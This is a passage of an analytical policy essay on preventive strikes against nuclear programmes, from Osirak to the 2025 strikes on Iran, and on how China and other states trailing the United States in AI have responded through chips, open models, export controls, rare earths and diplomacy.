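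Historians disagree about how much Dimona mattered. Avner Cohen, who wrote the standard history of the Israeli bomb, thinks the overflights alarmed Israeli leaders and made them more willing to attack, but that the reactor was not why Nasser started the crisis. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007) that the Soviet Union provoked the crisis in order to have the reactor destroyed. Most historians have not accepted this, because the evidence is largely indirect. Egypt's threats against the reactor did not stop the Israeli programme and, if Cohen is right, gave Israel another reason to strike before Egypt could.

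Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941, before nuclear weapons existed, is a clear case of a state fighting because its position was about to get worse. In 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from roughly 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to 30 per cent by 1944. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off about four-fifths of Japan's oil supply. The Japanese navy had reserves for two years at most. Admiral Nagano Osami, its chief of staff, compared the country to a patient who would waste away without an operation and might die during one.

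In the earlier model, a state that expects to have no chance later will fight if its chance of winning today is better than 12.5 per cent, so Nagano could prefer war without being optimistic. But the attack on Pearl Harbor could not close the gap, because it hit the existing fleet and the danger came from American shipyards, which Japan could not reach. Japan also had a peaceful alternative. The United States would have sold it oil again if it had withdrawn from China, but Japanese leaders refused to withdraw.

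| Attacker and date | Target | In what was it behind? | Was there already a war? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Allies, 1942–44 | Heavy-water plant in Norway | The bomb, as they wrongly feared | Yes | Interrupted production |
| Japan, 1941 | American Pacific fleet | Shipbuilding and industry | Not with the United States | Early victories, then defeat |
| Egypt, 1967 | Dimona, among other targets | The bomb | No | Attack cancelled |
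| Iran, 1980 | Osirak | Reactor technology | Yes | Minor damage |
| Iraq, 1991 | Dimona | The bomb | Yes | Missiles missed |

Every attack on a nuclear site in this table took place during an ongoing war. Fuhrmann's list of strikes contains no case of a trailing state bombing its rival's nuclear programme in peacetime.

A state too weak to match its rival's nuclear programme is often too weak to destroy it. After the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to attack Dimona and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither was interested. The leading state's nuclear sites may also be out of range or in unknown locations. The Soviet Union knew from its spies that the Americans were building a bomb, but the sites were out of reach in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, and the Soviets needed American help against Germany until 1945.

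The risk of retaliation also discourages a trailing state from attacking the leader's weapons programme. If the leader already has a few weapons, the attacker has to find all of them. Iraq's missile attacks in 1991 are the exception to Avey's prediction that non-nuclear states avoid such targets, but Iraq was already under heavy bombing by the strongest air force in the world and was trying to draw Israel into the war. A trailing state that is not yet at war can usually do better by building its own weapon, and it can cancel that programme later if it has misjudged the danger.

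### Who attacks, and whom

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied what makes a country likely to attack another's nuclear facilities. They collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country carried out or seriously considered such an attack, and used statistical models to compare these pairs of countries with pairs in which neither country considered one. They expected a potential attacker to feel more threatened if the two countries had fought before, if the one with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were far apart.

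The results supported this account. Past violent conflict was a strong predictor, with an estimated effect almost three times its standard error. A later team reran the original data and code and got the same figure, but did not test it under different assumptions. Fuhrmann later gave most weight to past conflict and autocracy. Israel bombed the reactor in Iraq, which it had fought in 1948 and 1973, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was hostile and may have wanted a bomb. All the strikes on states without nuclear weapons were against non-democracies, while the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India pursued or explored nuclear weapons without being attacked.

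Attacks have been so rare that these factors are hard to separate. By one count there were sixteen between 1942 and 2007, and the attacks on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey targeted only the programmes of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Saddam's Iraq was autocratic, had fought several neighbours and had fallen out with the West, so it fits every explanation. The list of attacks that governments considered but did not carry out is probably uneven too, because American archives are far more open than Soviet or Chinese ones.

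Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the risks of retaliation and international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann writes that India spared Kahuta partly for fear that "the international community would condemn us", that Bush worried about blowback over Syria, and that military costs helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. One possible explanation is that governments draw up plans in response to a threat, but decide whether to carry them out based on the likely consequences. The effect of threat would then be easier to detect than the effect of consequences in a dataset that includes attacks governments only considered.

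The number of sites matters too. Israel had to destroy one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria, but Fuhrmann counted six facilities in Iran that an attacker would probably need to hit.

### Did Osirak slow Iraq down?

Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in an air raid in 1981. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb ten years later, when the United States went to war over Kuwait. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the man who had commanded the Israeli air force during the raid for making the Gulf War easier.

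Critics doubt that the reactor would have produced a bomb. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been on the site. If Iraq had been caught diverting material, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel.

Iraq's response is the strongest evidence against the raid. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult than making plutonium. The programme was badly inefficient, but by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam increased both the number of scientists and the funding tenfold.

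Both sides can accept most of these facts but disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor. Saddam had been interested in nuclear weapons before 1981, and he might have started a serious programme anyway, perhaps when his war with Iran began to go badly. But Braut-Hegghammer's finding makes it difficult to count the raid as a clear success, because Iraq replaced the destroyed reactor, which inspectors had been able to visit, with plants that nobody outside the country knew about.

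American bombers damaged Iraq's known nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War, but many bombs missed, and some plants escaped because the Americans did not know that they existed or where they were. After Iraq lost the war, UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme. Iraq admitted them because it had been defeated and was under heavy sanctions, conditions that an air raid alone would not have created.

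If a strike delays a nuclear programme but makes the target more determined, its value depends on how far ahead the attacker looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 30 per cent chance of getting the bomb without a strike, and would have it in five years if it succeeded. A strike delays that date to ten years but raises the chance to 60 per cent. Multiplying the chance by the number of years the rival would have the bomb gives a rough measure of the danger.

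| How far ahead the attacker looks | Danger without a strike | Danger with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5 | 0 |
| 15 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 6 |

The strike would attract a leader who expects to leave office within ten years, but not one thinking about the next generation. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the general problem the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

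Syria is a better example of success. As far as anyone knows, it did not rebuild the reactor at al-Kibar, and in 2011 it fell into civil war. It had depended on North Korea for the design and had little nuclear industry of its own with which to rebuild. On the whole, peacetime attacks have delayed their targets modestly, and raids during wars have done less, often because the attacker missed or had poor intelligence. Attacks have worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest evidence that one is coming and the weakest legal case.

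The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a country may recover from an attack and move its nuclear program underground while the attacker feels falsely secure. It rates this risk highest for countries with advanced nuclear industries. Iran had several large sites and a far more developed nuclear industry than Iraq had in 1981 or Syria had in 2007.

### How far the attacks set Iran back

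Sabotage against Iran began well before the air strikes. Around 2009–10 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Israel is also widely believed to have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Sabotage is easier to deny than an air raid, so the victim can decline to retaliate without looking weak. But sabotage can do only limited damage if it is to stay secret. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and by 2013 had installed many more than it had before the attack.

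Officials' estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to many years. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. It found that bombs had collapsed the entrance at Fordow but not destroyed the underground halls, according to Fortune (2025). The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Al-Monitor (2025) reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe told Congress that recovery would take years, mainly because Iran had lost its only known plant for turning uranium into metal, a step in making a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several other estimates.

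| Source of the estimate | Date | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | June 2025 | A few months | Delay to the programme |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay to a weapon |
| CIA director | Late June 2025 | Years | Rebuilding what the strikes destroyed |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 29 June 2025 | "Matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
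| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | One to two years | Delay to the programme |
| American intelligence agencies | Reported in May 2026 | Nine months to a year | Time to build a bomb after deciding to |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Iran could need years to rebuild its large plants but only months to start a small one. A small plant might be enough, because the material Iran already had was close to weapons grade. Most of the officials also had an interest in which estimate people believed. The American and Israeli governments wanted to show that their attack had worked, and Grossi wanted Iran to let his inspectors back in.

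The last estimate is probably the most useful, since it compares the same quantity before and after. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that before the strikes of June 2025, American agencies thought Iran needed three to six months to build a weapon. If we take the middle of each range, the attack added about six months. The war that began in February 2026 had added no further delay by May, partly because the Americans mostly hit conventional targets, and perhaps also because few nuclear targets remained that bombs could reach.

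The agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb once it decided to do so. If Iran had begun in July 2025, it could have had a bomb by the summer of 2026. The agencies gave the same figure in May 2026, which suggests they did not think it had begun. The real delay therefore depends as much on Iranian intentions as on damage to buildings. It could also be longer than the estimate. David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks the killing of scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, because practical know-how is harder to replace than written knowledge.

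Iran's enriched uranium is the main uncertainty. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that he had no evidence of Iran repairing the damaged sites, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But his inspectors have not visited any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025. They believe much of the uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, but cannot check. The day before the Israeli attack, Iran told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. They planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and in November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium (Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*).

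The attacks have also made a negotiated limit harder to reach. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will get rid of its stockpile and stop enriching. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* quotes the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replying that fighting resumed fifteen days after the June agreement and asking why Iran should sign another that might not last two months. American analysts judged in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Iran faces its own commitment problem, because if it gives up the uranium, it loses its best means of holding the United States to a deal.

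It is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path after 1981. Its government denies wanting a bomb, but some Iranians have called for it to change its nuclear doctrine. Asked about this in November, Araghchi said the doctrine had not changed "for now" (JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*).

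## What states behind in AI have done so far

Nobody can measure an AI programme the way inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium before the war and work out how many bombs it would make. China is the closest rival of the United States in AI, and estimates of how far it trails range from a few months to many years, depending on whether they compare models, chips or military use.

### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

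In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models and American companies most of the strongest closed ones, so that lag roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The same month the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which many saw as a major step towards narrowing the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

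When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months, a model four months behind manages tasks half as long, and a model seven months behind manages tasks less than a third as long. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A laboratory may be using a stronger one internally, and its rivals have no good way of knowing.

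The gap in chips is much larger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind". His department had just helped tighten the export controls, so he had an interest in saying they worked. But making the best chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and the Dutch government has never let it ship to China.

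Chinese companies have kept their models close to the American ones by buying older American chips, renting newer ones abroad and using both efficiently. The chip shortage may still limit them in other ways, because a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, serves fewer users and can run fewer copies of its model at once. If AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, the number of copies could matter a great deal, and a shortage that hardly affects today's models could leave later ones far behind.

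Military use of AI is the hardest to compare because armies do not publish test results, and a state with slightly weaker models could still deploy them sooner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Two governments could therefore judge the military balance differently and both expect to win a war, which is one of the reasons Fearon gives for why bargaining fails.

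### China's chips and open models

China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. The controls made the effort more urgent, and in 2024 the fund began a third phase with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen. The machine had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

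Huawei has tried to make up for its weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Huawei processors. By one estimate, it has about 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia system and uses nearly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is manageable. Chip supply is a bigger problem, because the system needs more than five times as many chips and the factories that make them already struggle to produce enough.

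Releasing open-weight models also makes sense for companies short of chips. A firm that cannot serve customers worldwide from its own data centres can let them run the model on theirs. It gains users and influence abroad and makes it harder for American firms to charge high prices. These releases look like commercial decisions as much as national strategy, although the Chinese government has embraced them. They also leave little room for a bluff like Khrushchev's, because anyone can download the model and test it. A developer at a Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers at such laboratories worry Washington will restrict or ban their open models.

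Renting became more important after Washington stopped direct sales of the best chips. Business Standard reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Even if China's domestic capacity did not grow, its rented capacity would have to increase by half during 2027 to reach a third of the total.

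On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced American chips if it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is very little computing power for a company training a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

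### Smuggling, copying and theft

American officials and companies say that China has also caught up by breaking the rules. Prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. His claim rests on his own research, which he published on social media. Some of the chips could have been in rented data centres abroad, where using them was not necessarily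 illegal.

The accusation of copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used may have contained some.

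If distillation explains much of the progress, the Chinese laboratories are further behind than the lag in months suggests, because they would lose ground if American companies stopped offering their best models to the public. But DeepSeek has published methods of its own that American researchers take seriously, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Copied answers save design work but do not supply the scarce material, and the same was true of Fuchs's drawings of the plutonium bomb.

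There is less public evidence of theft by the Chinese state. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing the company's AI trade secrets while he was setting up a business in China. That November, the New York Times reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear", and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised.

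### The rare-earth threat

China's strongest response to the chip controls so far has been a threat to cut off rare earths, which American industry needs. These 17 metals are used in products such as the magnets in electric cars and missiles. China refines about 70 per cent of the world's supply according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), and more than 90 per cent according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

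China has used export controls on minerals to respond to both chip restrictions and tariffs. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, all useful in electronics or weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the ban was widely seen as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. In April 2025 China required export licences for seven rare earths, this time in response to President Trump's tariffs.

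China's October 2025 export controls were more closely connected to AI. They came ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. China restricted more elements and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, copying a method the United States had long used for semiconductors. The rules also required officials to review case by case any export meant for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

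Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States dropped the threatened tariff and suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China had got the leading state to take back a technology restriction, at least for a time. It is uncertain how much the rare earths contributed to this, because both sides also wanted to end a trade war.

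China's suspension of new rare earth controls was due to lapse on 10 November 2026. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China extended it the day before, to 10 January 2027. The American rule on rented chips followed a week later, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures. The suspension of its gallium and germanium ban was about to expire, and letting it lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate, but on 24 November China extended it to 27 January.

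Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing wants to stop the escalation of export controls and sees Trump as its best hope for that. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports her view that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. But China still requires licences to export the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and it still bans sales of the other minerals to American military users. It also extends the suspensions for only two months at a time, so the threat of renewed controls remains during the trade talks.

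China's leverage over minerals will probably weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, and each time China uses it, those countries have another reason to build faster. China therefore has some reason to use this leverage while it lasts, but also to threaten more often than it acts.

### AI in Chinese and Russian military thinking

China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up command, find targets and control drone swarms. Some see it as a chance to overtake the United States while the technology is new and the American lead in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft matters less. They held this view years before anyone measured a gap in language models.

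The Chinese armed forces can also use models that Chinese companies have built. Procurement notices and patents show military units and arms makers adopting DeepSeek's models, though a notice does not show how well a system works or whether anyone uses it.

Russia is much further behind. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia makes no advanced chips and has no model close to the frontier. In Ukraine it has added limited AI to cheap drones, often using imported chips, to help them find targets when jamming cuts the link to the operator. This is useful in a conventional war but doesn't narrow the gap in frontier models. Russia's main protection against a state with better AI is still its nuclear arsenal.

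Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system to launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the leadership. Soviet planners built it because they feared that American missiles would arrive too quickly for anyone to respond. AI could revive that fear, but there is no public evidence that AI has changed how Russia or China would launch nuclear weapons.

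China's nuclear build-up began too early to be a response to the AI gap. Analysts found the new missile silos in satellite photographs in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and the first broad chip controls, and China must have planned them well before that. American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, and the danger of a war over Taiwan, are more likely reasons for the build-up. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with an estimate in the low 200s for 2020.

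AI could give China a reason to keep building nuclear warheads. Some analysts fear that it will let the United States track submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon doubts this in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the targeted state can use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them, and that the attacker cannot test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, a state with a secure nuclear force can fall well behind in AI without facing conquest. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, so China might build more warheads even if the danger is imaginary.

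### Governance proposals and the US–China dialogue

China has proposed international rules for AI since 2023, and in 2025 it suggested a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. In a speech there in July 2026, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference.

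Gromyko's 1946 draft would have required the leading state to destroy its weapons. China asks for a say in the rules and wider access to the technology, which would also bring Chinese companies more customers, but it does not ask the United States to give up its best models. Smith's complaint that the Soviet plan was a bid for moral leadership also fits the Chinese proposals, although a poor country can get real use out of a free model. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, so the proposals have so far done more to win partners than to persuade Washington.

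Direct talks have made a little more progress. After Trump's visit in May, Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal AI dialogue, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) lists misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared concern. Negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

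Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected an exchange of methods for testing advanced models. There seem to be no reports of a separate November round. The scope of the incident channel remained unclear after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

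Bessent's main claim afterwards was that the two presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, this goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither version includes a way to check compliance.

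The governments may have little to send through the incident channel because the leading AI companies do not give them the information, as 李 and 赫德林 point out in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, a newspaper commentary on what such a channel needs. No federal law explicitly requires American companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills on the problem have stalled in Congress.

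So far the talks have not covered anything that would change the gap. The United States has not offered to relax its chip controls, and China has not offered to limit its models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why a larger bargain would be hard. Civilian and military AI are often functionally the same, so inspectors would have to look into each side's economic and military secrets. Inspectors under the Baruch Plan would have had recognizable sites to look for, such as uranium mines.

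### Middle powers

Most countries are behind both the United States and China and have no realistic prospect of leading, so they mainly have to decide how to get access to AI and on whose terms.

Some states are pooling resources. The European Union plans to raise €20 billion for large shared computing centres. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into discussions on supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents at the G7 in the summer of 2026. Other states are buying what they need. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large data centre campus with American companies. South Korea has arranged to get about 260,000 Nvidia chips and is also paying domestic companies to develop national models, which resembles nuclear hedging.

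A country can get most of an AI model's everyday benefits immediately by renting access to it, which was not possible with nuclear bombs. But the supplier can cut off access or change the terms. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the US government thinks these countries might pass the chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement in those countries by filing reports, but a Malaysian company operating in Malaysia cannot. The US Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

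The five governments lost easy access without being rivals of the United States. They are like an ally under a nuclear guarantee, which has to worry about its protector's disputes as well as its own. Chinese open-weight models offer them some insurance, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing later decides, though it still needs chips.

### Does the gap make an attack on Taiwan likelier?

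The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. China claims Taiwan and could reach the factories behind the American lead in AI, whereas Japan in 1941 could not reach the American shipyards that were about to leave its navy behind.

The gap in AI could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely for three reasons. If American AI is about to become a military advantage, China's chances in a war over Taiwan will fall, so the commitment problem gives it a reason to attack sooner. An attack or blockade could also cut the United States off from new chips. And because American controls already keep TSMC's best chips from China, Beijing has less to lose if the factories stop.

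The bargaining model shows how much the first part depends on China's forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war over Taiwan now, that the war would destroy 40 per cent of what is at stake, and that δ is 0.9 as before. China then attacks if the left side of the condition is above 0.1.

| China's expected chance later | Left side | What China does |
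|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent (its own forces are improving) | Below 0 | Waits |
| 30 per cent (American AI helps somewhat) | 0.078 | Waits |
| 20 per cent (American AI helps a great deal) | 0.132 | Attacks |

China's forces in the region have grown stronger for decades, and its AI companies seem to be keeping up. A Chinese leader who believes in both trends has good reason to be patient.

The other two parts have weaknesses too. An attack would stop new chips from reaching the United States, but those already in American data centres would keep working, and China would lose its own supplies from Taiwan. Seizing the factories would help little without foreign machines, spare parts and engineers. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, so an attack on Taiwan will deny the United States less each year. This weakens China's reason to attack for chips, though a government set on doing so would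 want to act soon.

Little in Chinese sources supports the argument that AI has changed China's plans for Taiwan. The best-known statement is a 2022 speech by Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-linked think tank, who said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She was talking about sanctions and supply chains, and she does not make policy. Beijing's claim to Taiwan dates from 1949. At Shenzhen, Xi raised AI and Taiwan separately, according to Global Times. A government planning an attack because of AI would be unlikely to announce it, so the public record cannot rule out the motive. But the argument currently rests on reasoning about incentives, and no known Chinese decision supports it.

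China wants political concessions over Taiwan. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, expected Beijing to press Washington to move closer to China's position, and urged Trump not to use arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip. Chinese state media reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, which was already long-standing American policy. China's demands over Taiwan are old, so they do not count as seeking compensation for a gap in AI unless China starts to press them harder because of that gap.

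### Is China racing to superintelligence?

How the Chinese government will respond to a wider gap depends on what it thinks it is competing for. One view is that it wants to reach AGI or superintelligence first. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) write that both governments have made AI leadership a strategic imperative and that leading companies in both countries are racing to AGI. The founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's ultimate aim is superintelligence.

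Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". On this reading, Beijing mainly wants to use AI widely in factories, public services and the army. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including more than 70 per cent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027, but no date for AGI. Alibaba has promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, less than each of the four biggest American investors in data centres spent in 2025 alone.

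China's chip purchases support the second reading. The United States now lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China builds up its own chip industry. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the weaker H20 in 2025. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two would probably want every chip it could get, even if buying them hurt its own chipmakers. One that expected decades of competition might give up some computing power now to be independent later.

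This evidence is not conclusive. Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad, and if so, the November rule should bring more orders. A secret state project could also exist alongside the public plans, as the Soviet one did. But the Soviet government turned its small atomic project into a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, and nothing the Chinese government has done in public about AGI looks similar. Much of what it has done, including subsidising chips and training engineers, would make sense whether or not it is racing to build AGI, and would leave it better placed to race if it later decided to.

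### Which of the older responses have appeared

| Response | Has it appeared? | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Yes | China's chips and models |
| Offset | In part | Huawei's large clusters of weaker chips |
| Bluff | No clear case | Open models are easy to test |
| Conventional counterweight or limited war | Not because of AI | China's forces near Taiwan long predate the gap |
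| Compensation | No clear case | Chinese demands over Taiwan are older |
| Bargaining | Yes, on minor matters | The US–China dialogue and incident channel |
| Reliance on a stronger state | Yes | Middle powers buying American chips and services |
| Preventive attack | No publicly known case | Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but as part of a wider war |

The rare-earth controls do not fit any of these rows well. Somewhat like the Red Army in Europe, they threaten something the leading state values, but China can tighten them gradually and reverse them without killing anyone. The Soviet Union had no equally strong economic threat because it traded much less with the United States. A trailing state that can hurt the leader in this way has less need for riskier measures, at least until the leader finds other suppliers.

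## Whether a state losing an AI race would turn to sabotage or attack

There is no public evidence that China or the United States has attacked the other's AI programme. But China's models have been only months behind American ones, and China may expect to keep up. A state that expected to lose for good might act differently. On the bargaining account, it would attack only if it expected to be much weaker soon, recognised this in time to act, had a fair chance of preventing it and could bear the consequences of attacking. Most disagreements about the danger of war over AI are about one of these four conditions.

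### Would the lead be decisive?

Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such an advantage. A state with far better AI still could not safely attack a rival that can destroy several of its cities, unless it could first reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it would accept.

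Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection edited by Jim Mitre and colleagues, that a state could feel intolerably threatened even if its nuclear deterrent still worked. AI might make its other defences obsolete, or make its rival's economy grow so much faster that the balance of power changed without a war.

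Arithmetic supports Fearon's view that countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence. Suppose the trailing state has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the leader would have about a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, using a plan it had never been able to test.

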